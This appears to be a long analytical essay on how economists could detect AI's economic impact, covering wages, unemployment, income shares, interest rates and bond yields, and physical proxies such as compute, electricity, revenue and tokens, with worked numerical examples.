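Real GDP measures what an economy produces. National accountants can also measure who receives the income, which goes to workers as wages and to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software) as profits, rent and interest. If machines were rapidly taking over work, many people would expect fewer jobs, lower wages, a larger share of income for owners and, less obviously, higher interest rates, though some of these expectations are poorly supported.

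### The pay rise of April 2020

In April 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the American economy, employers cut about 20 million jobs. Average hourly pay in private firms rose by nearly 5% that month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The average rose because hotels, bars and restaurants had laid off almost half their staff, and these low-paid workers were no longer counted in it. Hardly anyone had received a raise. Economists call this a composition effect. The same effect misled the translation ministry when only certified legal work remained in its price survey.

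Suppose 40 workers earn $15 an hour and 60 earn $40, so the average wage is $30. Employers lay off 20 of the low-paid workers and cut everyone else's pay by 2%. The average wage of the remaining 80 rises 10% to $33.08, even though all 100 of the original workers are worse off.

Statisticians can avoid this by following the same people. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta matches survey answers that individuals gave twelve months apart and publishes the median change in their pay, which did not jump in April 2020. In the example, this method correctly shows a fall of 2%. But it can only use people who had a wage at both dates, so it also leaves out the 20 who lost their jobs. If their new pay is counted as zero, the original group's earnings per hour previously worked fell by 12%.

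AI could raise or lower average pay. The average will rise if firms stop employing junior staff. But if AI replaces 20 workers who earn $40 an hour in a workforce of 100, the average will fall from $30 to $27.50, even though nobody's hourly pay is cut. A report on wages during rapid automation therefore needs to include at least the average wage, the wage change for people who kept their jobs, and the number who lost them.

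### People who stop looking for work

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force (the employed plus the unemployed). American statisticians generally count a jobless person as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. In a labour force of 1,000 people with 41 unemployed, the rate is 4.1%. If one of the 41 gives up looking, the rate falls to 40/999, or 4.0%, even though nobody has found a job.

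The latest American figures look much like this. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, or roughly 0.1%. It had shrunk by a million over the year.

Economists disagree about what this means. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, quoted by Rainey, called the report "awesomely strong", since an economy near full employment has few idle people left to hire. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), was more measured. Job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which Baker thought was enough to keep unemployment from rising because net immigration was close to zero.

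Pay gives some reason to doubt Weinberg. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and employers who are desperate for staff usually have to raise pay faster than that. None of these figures can show whether AI played a part, because retirement and low immigration also shrink a labour force. The job counts are also rough. The same report cut the estimates for September and October by 78,000 in total, or 39,000 a month, nearly as much as the average gain Baker cited.

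The percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is more robust for this purpose. It doesn't depend on whether people without jobs are looking for work, and retirement hardly affects it. If AI were pushing people out of work altogether, this percentage would fall even if the unemployment rate didn't rise.

### Exposed occupations and layoffs blamed on AI

National totals combine AI's effects with everything else that affects the economy, so researchers compare occupations. They score each occupation's "exposure", meaning how much of its work AI could do, and check whether employment in highly exposed occupations has fallen relative to the rest.

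The best-known result of this kind comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from a large American payroll company in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022, even after they allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall, and pay changed little. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and detected no effect on hours or earnings (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025).

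The two findings are compatible because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the hours of anyone it already employs. The American result could also have causes besides AI. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and allowing for firm-wide shocks removes only part of this effect. Both studies also cover periods when AI systems were much weaker than in late 2026.

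Comparisons between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations will get harder to interpret as AI improves, because they need the other occupations to be unaffected. Suppose employment at first falls 10% in exposed occupations and not at all in the others, and the falls later reach 20% and 15%. The gap narrows from 10 points to 5, even though employment has fallen further in both groups. Researchers should therefore publish the change in each group as well as the difference between them.

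Layoffs that firms attribute to AI are weaker evidence. Some executives have a motive to blame AI for job cuts, because it makes them sound modern and blaming poor sales would worry investors. Other firms would rather not tell staff or politicians that software replaced anybody. Even an honest firm has to guess at the cause when it introduces AI, loses customers and reorganises in the same year. The count also misses jobs that firms decided not to fill, and hiring freezes may be the main way AI affects young workers. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so layoffs attributed to AI would have to become very numerous before we could learn much from them about the whole economy.

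### Why wages could rise, stall or collapse

It may seem obvious that wages must fall once machines can do everything people do. Economic theory doesn't support so firm a conclusion. The average wage is

w = s × Y/L,

where Y is output, L the number of workers and s the share of output that they receive. Full automation would almost certainly raise Y/L and lower s. If output per worker rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%, wages stay exactly where they were. If the share falls only to 12%, they double.

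Three simple economies show how much depends on the way machines and people combine. In each, machines can produce everything without people. The quantity of machines, K, grows from 1 to 100, while labour stays at 1 unit (a million people, say). Competition sets the wage equal to what one more unit of labour adds to output.

| How output depends on machines and people | Wage | Labour's share of output |
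|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable: Y = K + L | 1 → 1 | 50% → 1% |
| Interchangeable, but crowded onto fixed land: Y = √(K + L) | 0.35 → 0.05 | 25% → 0.5% |
| People still add something different: Y = (√K + √L)² | 2 → 11 | 50% → 9% |

In the first economy, a robot that can do someone's job for a few cents of electricity doesn't lower that person's wage, because each person still adds one unit however many robots there are. In the second, wages collapse because every extra machine makes land scarcer. In the third, wages rise more than fivefold because even a small difference between people and machines becomes valuable when machines are abundant.

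Wages could also fall if investors moved their money out of the tools that make people productive and into machines that work alone. They could fall too if automation temporarily outpaced the building of new equipment, leaving too few tools for the number of workers, though they might recover later. Some people could do badly in any of these economies if machines matched their particular skills.

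Wages remain a valid measure of what people earn by working, but they are a poor indicator of how far automation has gone, because real wages could keep rising until very late in the process. Calculating real wages also requires a deflator, which has its own problems.

### A capital share that stands still

Labour's share falls in all three economies, which start with machines that can already do everything. This suggests watching the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. But before machines can do everything, the capital share can stay the same through a great deal of automation, as Jones and Liu (2022) show in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*.

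Their model divides production into many tasks, all of them necessary. Machines do a fraction b of the tasks and people do the rest. Z is an index of how productive the machines are at the tasks they have taken over. The result is remarkably simple:

capital share = b/Z.

Automating another task raises b and moves income from workers to owners. Raising Z moves income the other way, because people need all the tasks and don't buy vastly more of one that gets cheaper. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which relative quantities change when relative prices change by 1%. Suppose it is 0.5 and machines become four times as productive at some task. The task's price falls to a quarter, but its quantity relative to total output only doubles, so its share of spending halves. Jones and Liu scale their index so that this counts as a doubling of Z.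 Each automated task then receives 1/Z of national income, and all the automated tasks together receive b/Z.

If b rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while Z rises from 1 to 2, the capital share stays at 30% (0.3/1 = 0.6/2), even though machines do twice as many tasks. With the same elasticity, the model's equation for output implies that output per worker rises by a factor of (0.7/0.4)², or about three. Wages also roughly triple, because labour's share is unchanged and people concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do.

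A rising capital share is ambiguous too. It may mean that automation has sped up, or that automation is continuing at the same pace while improvements in existing machines have slowed. Jones and Liu suggest that the second may explain why labour's share and productivity growth both declined in recent decades. If so, it would be a mistake to read the rising capital share as a sign of faster technical progress, because progress actually slowed.

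The standoff lasts only as long as b and Z grow at the same rate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate three futures in a related model. If machines eventually take over every task, the capital share rises to 100% and growth explodes. If a small set of tasks always needs people, spending gradually concentrates on those tasks and the capital share falls to zero. In an intermediate case, the capital share stays constant. Output per person looks very similar on all three paths for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from GDP which path the economy was on. We could tell from the capital share, but perhaps only near the end.

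Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary. They estimated the fraction of tasks automated in each industry by asking ChatGPT, which they call the weakest part of their results. The broad pattern depends less on those estimates than on the assumption that tasks are complements, with an elasticity below 1. If AI made machines and people easy to substitute for each other, the elasticity would rise above 1 and cheaper machine work would take a larger share of spending. Both forces would then push the capital share up, so its direction would no longer be ambiguous. Jones and Liu think past evidence favours an elasticity below 1, although economists still disagree.

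The other remedy is to measure b or Z separately, for example with a survey of which tasks firms have handed to machines or a price index for machine work. Without such a measure, a high capital share has several possible explanations, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rates it as strong evidence of an AI takeoff and rates real interest rates as neutral. The capital share also depends on how accountants divide a self-employed plumber's income between wages and a return on the van. A multinational can also raise a country's capital share by moving patents there, as happened in Ireland.

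### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Jobs, wages and income shares describe the present or the recent past. Interest rates on long-term loans depend on what lenders and borrowers expect, so they might give advance warning of a transformation.

A person can spend one more unit today or lend it for a year at a real (after-inflation) interest rate r. An extra unit of spending is worth less to someone who already consumes a lot. Economists often model this by assuming that an extra unit adds c^(−a) to satisfaction when consumption is c, where a measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If a = 1, an extra unit is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. People are also impatient, so they discount next year's satisfaction at a rate d.

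Lending one unit costs c₀^(−a) in satisfaction now and brings back 1 + r units next year, each worth c₁^(−a)/(1 + d). In equilibrium the cost and the benefit are equal, and rearranging gives

1 + r = (1 + d) × (c₁/c₀)^a.

If consumption grows at the rate g, then c₁/c₀ = 1 + g. Taking logarithms and using continuously compounded rates turns this into

r = d + a × g.

Economists call it the Ramsey rule. With impatience of 1% a year it gives the following real interest rates.

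| Dislike of uneven consumption (a) | Growth of 2% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 61% |

People who expect to be much richer soon want to save less and borrow more, so interest rates must rise until someone is willing to lend. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this to AI and adds that fear of extinction also raises rates, because saving is pointless if nobody will be alive to spend the money. An annual extinction risk h works like extra impatience, so that r = d + h + a × g, and a risk of 5% a year adds about 5 percentage points to the interest rate. A very high rate would therefore indicate that investors expected rapid growth or feared extinction, but not which of the two.

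Long-term bond prices should fall well before growth accelerates. Suppose growth is 2% for 20 years and then 30% for ten. With a = 1, the average interest rate over the 30 years is (20 × 3% + 10 × 31%)/30, or about 12.3%. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today at a rate of 3%, but only about $2.50 at 12.3%. Anyone still holding such bonds when other investors came to expect the boom would lose nearly everything, so bondholders have a strong reason to sell first.

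When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument online in 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably not coming in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

The academic version tests whether the link between growth and rates holds in ordinary times. Many earlier studies found a weak link or none, but they mostly estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which works badly when inflation is changing fast. Chow and colleagues instead used professional forecasts covering 89 countries and inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with a price index, from countries including the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real rates, and higher rates were followed by faster growth over the next ten years or more. These results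 support the link, but the data include no growth close to 30%, and overlapping ten-year periods provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate periods would.

The argument applies only to long-term rates. Over a year or two, high rates and low growth go together because a central bank slows the economy when it raises rates.

Share prices are a poorer guide, because even someone certain that transformative AI was coming could not tell from this theory alone whether the stock market should go up. Fast growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless.

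### Bond yields around 30 AI releases

If investors think AI will speed up growth, impressive new AI models should raise long-term bond yields, the annual returns that bonds offer at their current prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that yields fell instead.

They collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds (TIPS) moved from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. Because many of these windows overlap, they used a regression that adds up the effects of neighbouring releases. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 days before the release, perhaps because outside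 testers often get early access.

To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. With a 15-day window on each side, and a correction for testing many kinds of bond, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. With the 30-day window, the figure was 13%. A second method, which keeps the real release dates and shifts the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. The overall finding is therefore only suggestive.

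The evidence is stronger when the releases are split by how forecasts changed around them. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, the predicted date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Only the first group had statistically significant falls in yields, and random dates would match those falls less than 1% of the time with the shorter window. The pattern held when any single release was removed, but removing certain combinations of two or three made it statistically insignificant.

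If a = 2, the Ramsey rule taken literally implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year. Over 30 releases that comes to about 1.5 points, which would mean that a run of AI successes had made investors much more pessimistic about growth. Another possible explanation, that each release lowered the yearly chance of extinction or of such abundance that money no longer matters, can account for at most part of the bond price changes. A change in that chance would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity equally, but their relative prices also moved.

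Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. The data support the slightly weaker claim that investors in government bonds respond to AI news, but do not show what those investors expect AI to do.

### Where the interest-rate argument is weak

The simple rule treats everyone as one person with one income. If AI's gains go to a few shareholders while most savers fear for their jobs, the savers will want safe assets and accept low interest. Suppose someone with a = 2 has a 90% chance of a 30% rise in income and a 10% chance of losing half of it. The average outcome is a 22% rise. The exact formula would give an interest rate of 50% if that rise were certain, but it gives 8% when the risk is included.

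Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that develops this idea into a full model. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, and investors demand an extra return of more than 20% for holding shares. In his earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise because people compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives. Since expectations of transformative AI lower rates in one model and raise them in the other, low rates are poor evidence that investors expect little from AI.

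Some indirect evidence suggests that ownership matters. In Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fall around the release of closed models and rise around the release of models that anyone can download. That would make sense if investors expected freely available models to spread the gains more widely, although the sample is small and other explanations are possible. Andrews and Farboodi discuss two more possible explanations for the falling yields. Rich households save a large part of any windfall, and AI profits might make the US government a safer borrower. The second explanation implies that insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price hardly moved that way.

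Other forces also move interest rates. Many estimates put the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, about one percentage point higher than in 2020, and some economists credit AI. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the rate's movements in three-day windows around AI news. It fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and central bank meetings for none of it. They call the rise a puzzle. Their method could miss beliefs that change gradually between the selected dates, but their results don't support reading the higher rate as a forecast of an AI boom.

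Investors may be wrong about AI. Bond markets combine traders' knowledge well, but few traders specialise in AI, and a bet on a boom in the 2040s could lose money for years before it paid off. The return is also unattractive because it would arrive when everyone is rich and extra money matters less. Someone who expects extinction cannot collect on a bet and can only borrow to spend now, up to the bank's limit.

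New goods could stop interest rates from reflecting faster growth, even if investors had perfect foresight. The Ramsey rule links growth to interest rates by assuming that extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If new products keep appearing, as in Trammell's argument about GDP, an extra dollar may remain almost as valuable as before, and people will keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept that faster growth would then leave interest rates unchanged, although extinction risk would still raise them.

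Finally, the price index behind inflation-linked bonds can be wrong. If it overstates inflation by one point a year, a bond's true real return is the quoted yield plus one point. AI could widen such an error by making many things cheaper in ways that the index misses. Suppose investors require a true real return of 2% and expect the index to overstate inflation by 0.5 points. The quoted yield is then 1.5%. If they later expect rapid growth and require 5%, but also expect the index to overstate inflation by 3.5 points, the quoted yield stays at 1.5%.

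## Using counts of computing power, energy and AI revenue

A faulty price index cannot distort a count of chips or kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy however much the economy changes. In wartime America, counts of tanks were still meaningful even though dollar totals were unreliable. But most readers want to know things like how much work AI systems are doing, and counts of chips or kilowatt-hours don't measure this directly because the amount of work done with each can change.

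### Electricity as a substitute for GDP

The closest precedent comes from the former communist countries in the 1990s. Their statistical offices missed much of the new private trade, and many businesses hid from tax officials and regulators. Istvan Dobozi and Gerhard Pohl proposed in a World Bank newsletter using electricity consumption instead of GDP, since it had fallen less than official output. If electricity was the better guide, official figures had exaggerated the slump. *The Informal Economy in Eastern Europe* (1997), from the German research institute DIW, reports that Dobozi and Pohl found only a small gap between the two measures in countries such as Poland and Hungary but a very large one in the former Soviet Union.

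Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996), in *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, turned this gap into an estimate of the hidden economy. Their method needs an elasticity, ε, which here means the percentage change in electricity use that accompanies a 1% change in output:

growth of total output = growth of electricity use / ε

hidden output = total output − official output.

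Internationally, ε is usually close to 1, and their first calculation sets it at exactly 1. As a starting point, they assumed from earlier studies that 12% of Soviet output was hidden in 1989. This gives the following figures for Ukraine:

| Ukraine (total output in 1989 = 100) | 1989 | 1991 | 1993 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, from electricity | 100 | 97.8 | 84.6 | 74.7 |
| Official output | 88 | 73.2 | 51.4 | 38.8 |
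| Hidden output | 12 | 24.6 | 33.2 | 35.9 |
| Hidden share of total | 12% | 25% | 39% | 48% |

Official output fell by 56% in five years, but total output fell by only 25%. The assumed initial hidden share has little effect on the 1994 estimate, since starting at 8% or 16% would give a hidden share of 46% or 50%. Across 16 countries, Kaufmann and Kaliberda's main estimates of the hidden share in 1994 ranged from about 10% in Uzbekistan to more than half in Georgia and Azerbaijan. These estimates assume different elasticities for different groups of countries.

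They knew ε might not stay at 1. Idle factories still use some power, so electricity per unit of output tends to rise in a slump, while higher power prices and the decline of heavy industry lower it. They hoped these effects would roughly cancel. Their most cautious assumptions lowered Ukraine's hidden share only to 44%.

The choice of which electricity to count made a bigger difference. *The Informal Economy in Eastern Europe* left out household electricity use, which had kept rising, and set ε at 0.85. On those assumptions, Ukraine's total output had fallen 41% by 1994, and the hidden share was 34%. In surveys, private firms put the unofficial part of their activity at 47% to 59%, and state firms at about a third, so a national figure of either 34% or 48% is plausible.

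Hanousek and Palda (2004), in *Mission Implausible III*, object that electricity use per unit of output was changing too irregularly for anyone to assume a value of ε. Czech iron and steel production fell from 21 million to 6 million tonnes between 1990 and 1997, which cut electricity use by far more than it cut output. Households also replaced coal stoves with gas and electric heating and bought dishwashers and computers. Energy use per $1,000 of Czech GDP fell by about 30% between 1989 and 1998, while the European Union's hardly changed. That comparison isn't decisive, because it covers all energy, not just electricity, and divides by official GDP, which is the figure in doubt.

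Their evidence from Slovakia is harder to dismiss. One version of the electricity method shows the hidden economy shrinking from 17.6% to 14.6% between 1992 and 1994, while a version based on household electricity shows it growing from 14.7% to 22.3%. Mária Lackó, who devised the household version, also doubted the simpler method. In *Do Power Consumption Data Tell the Story?* (1999), she compared 18 post-socialist economies and found that changes in economic structure explained differences in electricity intensity better than the hidden economy did.

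When Feige and Urban extended the estimates to 25 countries and to 2001 in *Estimating the Size and Growth of Unrecorded Economic Activity in Transition Countries*, the method gave many hidden economies a negative size, which is impossible. To see how this can happen, suppose official output is 88 and hidden output is 12, and efficiency gains let official output grow by 20%, to 105.6, with no extra electricity. The method still puts total output at 100, so it puts hidden output at −5.6.

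Feige and Urban conclude that the method cannot measure the size of the hidden economy but that its growth rates remain usable. I would accept the growth rates only for short periods. They are less sensitive to a wrong starting share, but in the example the method also gives zero growth when official output alone has grown by a fifth. Industry changes less over a single year, so a one-year growth rate is safer. Aris (2026) uses a one-year change in *Russia's falling power demand highlights growing stagnation*, treating a fall in Russian electricity use in 2025 as a sign of a weakening economy.

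Researchers have used one physical proxy, night-time light, more carefully. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP growth with the growth of light seen from satellites. Officials have little control over this light, as with Old Mutual's share price in London. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper gives results for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same growth in light came with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies, which suggests that autocracies overstate growth by about 35%, for example by reporting 2% growth as 2.7%.

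This comparison doesn't require a fixed amount of light per unit of output, so more efficient lamps don't bias it if they spread equally fast in both kinds of country. Something other than lying could make the link between light and reported output differ between them, but an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), finds that economic structure, urbanisation and electrification do not explain the gap. It also finds a larger gap when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez adds that the inflated items are mostly public investment and government consumption, not trade, which outsiders can check. Differences in lighting are unlikely to produce that pattern.

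### More chips, better chips, better algorithms

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates the world's AI computing power from chip sales. Exact sales numbers are often unavailable, so it uses financial reports and analysts' estimates. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would provide the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the January 2026 total for chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

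Sold chips may still be waiting for a power connection, so sales overstate the number in use. The location of chips is less certain than their number. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports, which would fit smuggling. Smuggled chips are included in the world total but may be listed under the wrong country.

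The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit calculations had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6/2.6). The count of computing power understated the growth in agent capacity, even though the unit being counted had not changed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new Inference Performance Index, published that month to change how the group measures capacity for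 running models.

Some of Epoch AI's figures distinguish growth in the number of chips from growth in the power of each chip. Shipments of Google's TPU chips by the manufacturer Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip shipped therefore became about 1.2 times as powerful (2 ÷ 1.65).

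Algorithms add another factor:

possible work = chips × operations per chip × tasks per operation.

A hypothetical company's stock of chips grows from 1 million to 1.5 million in a year. The average chip performs 1.7 times as many operations and draws 1.2 times as much electricity. Better algorithms complete the same task with a third of the operations.

| What someone counts | Growth in a year |
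|---|---|
| Chips (1.5) | 1.5-fold |
| Electricity at full use (1.5 × 1.2) | 1.8-fold |
| Operations (1.5 × 1.7) | 2.55-fold |
| Tasks the chips could complete (1.5 × 1.7 × 3) | 7.65-fold |

More chips account for 20% of the growth, better chips for 26% and algorithms for 54%. These shares are calculated by taking logarithms, which turns the product of the three factors into a sum, 0.41 + 0.53 + 1.10. A hardware count completely leaves out the contribution from algorithms.

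The algorithmic part is also the hardest to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware and suppliers' pricing account for some of the decline, but the range is too wide to convert operations into work with a single number.

### A legal threshold that drifts

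Some laws single out models for extra scrutiny based on training compute, the number of operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

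But the abilities that 10²⁵ operations can produce change every year. If algorithms need a third as many operations each year to produce the same abilities, a model that required 10²⁵ operations in 2024 requires 10²⁵/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, in 2026, which is well below the threshold.

The EU threshold also falls behind the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run in its data through the end of 2025 is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 50 times the threshold, and at fivefold yearly growth, compute increases that much in under two and a half years.

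A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are far behind the frontier, while missing new ones that are as capable as those it used to cover. Raising it would exclude more of the models that are far behind but also miss more of the capable small ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. The Act allows the European Commission to amend the threshold, but the right direction depends on whether the law is meant to find dangerous abilities or the leading developers. Training compute also excludes the computing a model does after training, and developers can often get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer. I think a threshold is defensible as an easy way to choose which models to test, but a model below it could still be dangerous.

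### What electricity use can show

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven in ten seconds. The amount of AI activity must therefore be very large, but we can't tell from total power use how much of it is queries and how much is training.

Electricity use can also help check chip counts, because a company cannot run a million chips on enough power for half a million. The check works only if somebody meters the electricity separately. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, but that estimate is derived from the hardware, so it cannot confirm the chip count.

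The conversion between watts and computing power also varies. The worldwide estimate implies about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre at New Carlisle, which Amazon operates for the AI company Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and uses 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Differences in the chips, and in whether the figures include cooling, may explain the gap. Using one ratio for every site could give estimates that are wrong by a factor of two.

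Coyle and Poquiz suggest that growth in national electricity output is a useful indicator of AI use, partly because it is easy to measure. I am more doubtful, because other changes in electricity use can be as large as those from data centres. If data centres use 5% of a country's electricity and their consumption grows by 30%, national consumption rises by 1.5%. A cold winter could cause the same rise, and the closure of an aluminium smelter could hide it. Metering data centres separately would isolate their consumption, though many of their users may be abroad.

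When efficiency improves, electricity use can miss most of the growth in AI work. The company above uses 1.8 times as much electricity but can do 7.65 times as much work, so its work per kilowatt-hour more than quadruples. Flat electricity use is therefore weak evidence that AI activity has stalled. A steep rise is better evidence of growth, since companies have little reason to pay for power they don't need. Forecasts of data centres' electricity use also vary widely. Those that Coyle and Poquiz collect for the United States range from 7% to 18% growth a year up to 2030, which over six years is a rise of 50% or 170%.

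Trammell thinks energy is the right measure for one question, how quickly we "spend the cosmic endowment", by which he means the finite resources of the universe that humanity could eventually use. Efficiency gains do not make the measure less valid, because the question is how much people use up, not what they get for it. The type of energy does matter, because burning gas depletes a stock, while solar panels capture light that the sun would emit anyway.

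### Sales, free use and tokens

Revenue reflects what buyers think a service is worth, which hardware counts don't, because each sale means a buyer expected the service to be worth at least its price. Repeat purchases are better evidence of value than first ones, since many firms are still experimenting.

The accounts that companies file with regulators are the best source for revenue, because they cover a stated period and misreporting carries legal penalties. AI companies and commentators often use annualised revenue instead, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If sales have grown 10% a month to reach $1 billion in the latest month, annualised revenue is $12 billion, but sales over the past twelve months were about $7.5 billion. Comparisons between companies should use one definition of revenue, as Epoch AI did in February 2026 when it projected that Anthropic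 could overtake OpenAI in annualised revenue by the middle of the year.

When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than the amount of work sold. If the company in the example sells all the work its chips can do, and the price per task falls by 80%, its revenue grows by a factor of 1.53 (7.65 × 0.2), barely more than its number of chips. Revenue growth is therefore a lower bound on growth in quantity while prices are falling, but estimates of the true quantity depend heavily on the price index.

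| Fall in price over the year | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|
| 40%, as in Zhu's main hedonic index | 3.3-fold |
| 9-fold, the low end of Epoch AI's range | 18-fold |
| 900-fold, the high end | 1,800-fold |

Revenue also leaves out free users, who were the great majority of OpenAI's users in the 2025 figures that Coyle and Poquiz cite. It leaves out the work that AI companies use AI to do for themselves rather than sell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

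Sales between AI firms have the opposite effect. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI tool, whose maker pays $60 to a model developer, which pays $40 to a cloud company. The three suppliers report $200 of revenue, although the law firm spent only $100. The overlap is probably large, since Epoch AI finds that computing accounts for most of AI companies' expenses. If the cloud company also invests $1 billion in the developer, which spends it on the cloud company's servers, reported sales rise by $1 billion without any new customer. Counting only payments from buyers outside the industry avoids both problems, but company accounts rarely give enough detail to identify those buyers.

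Token counts include free use and do not depend on prices, but they do not measure how much useful work AI does, because a million tokens might produce a legal document or junk. SemiAnalysis contrasts them with horsepower, which let people compare engines with horses because an engine and a horse that lift the same weight to the same height have done the same job.

The number of tokens per job isn't stable either. If a model answers a question in 500 tokens and its successor writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before giving the same answer, the count rises 20-fold. If the next model needs only 2,000, the count falls by 80% and the customer loses nothing. Tokens are also easy to inflate, like the ministry's subsidised words. An employee whose manager rewards AI use can raise the count by having an agent reread the same files all night.

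SemiAnalysis cites Anthropic data from March 2026 in which computing and mathematics accounted for 37% of tokens, yet software investment's contribution to American GDP had stayed on its earlier trend. SemiAnalysis interprets this as an early sign of valuable work that the national accounts miss. The data would also fit many tokens being used for work of little value, and the token count would be the same in either case.

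### Limits, growth and effects

| Measure | Limit on activity | Growth of activity | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed computing power | Best | Good for operations, too low for work | Very weak |
| Separately metered data-centre electricity | Good | Fair, often too low | Very weak |
| Capacity for a fixed kind of work, such as running agents | Good while methods stay the same | Best | Weak |
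| Revenue from outside buyers | None | Lower bound while prices fall | Best of these, but weak |
| National electricity output | Very loose | Weak | Very weak |
| Tokens | None | Weak | Very weak |

Installed computing power ranks first as a limit because nobody can perform more operations than the machines allow. But it is a reliable limit on work for only about a year, because better algorithms can do more with the same operations. In the example, algorithms alone tripled what the same hardware could do.

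None of these measures is good evidence of AI's effects, so measuring those effects requires different counts. SemiAnalysis ranks public evidence that AI can replace or assist workers. In rising order of strength, its ranking includes a seller's claim that its product could do the job, a firm's statement that it uses AI in its regular operations, a successful defence of AI work in court and, strongest of all, an insurer's agreement to cover the risk of failure. SemiAnalysis had found no examples from courts or insurers. In Coyle and Poquiz's comparison with steam power, counts of new factories and urban textile workers would have revealed the technology's effects. For AI, an equivalent might be the number of court cases closed or medicines approved, together with the number of people who worked on them.

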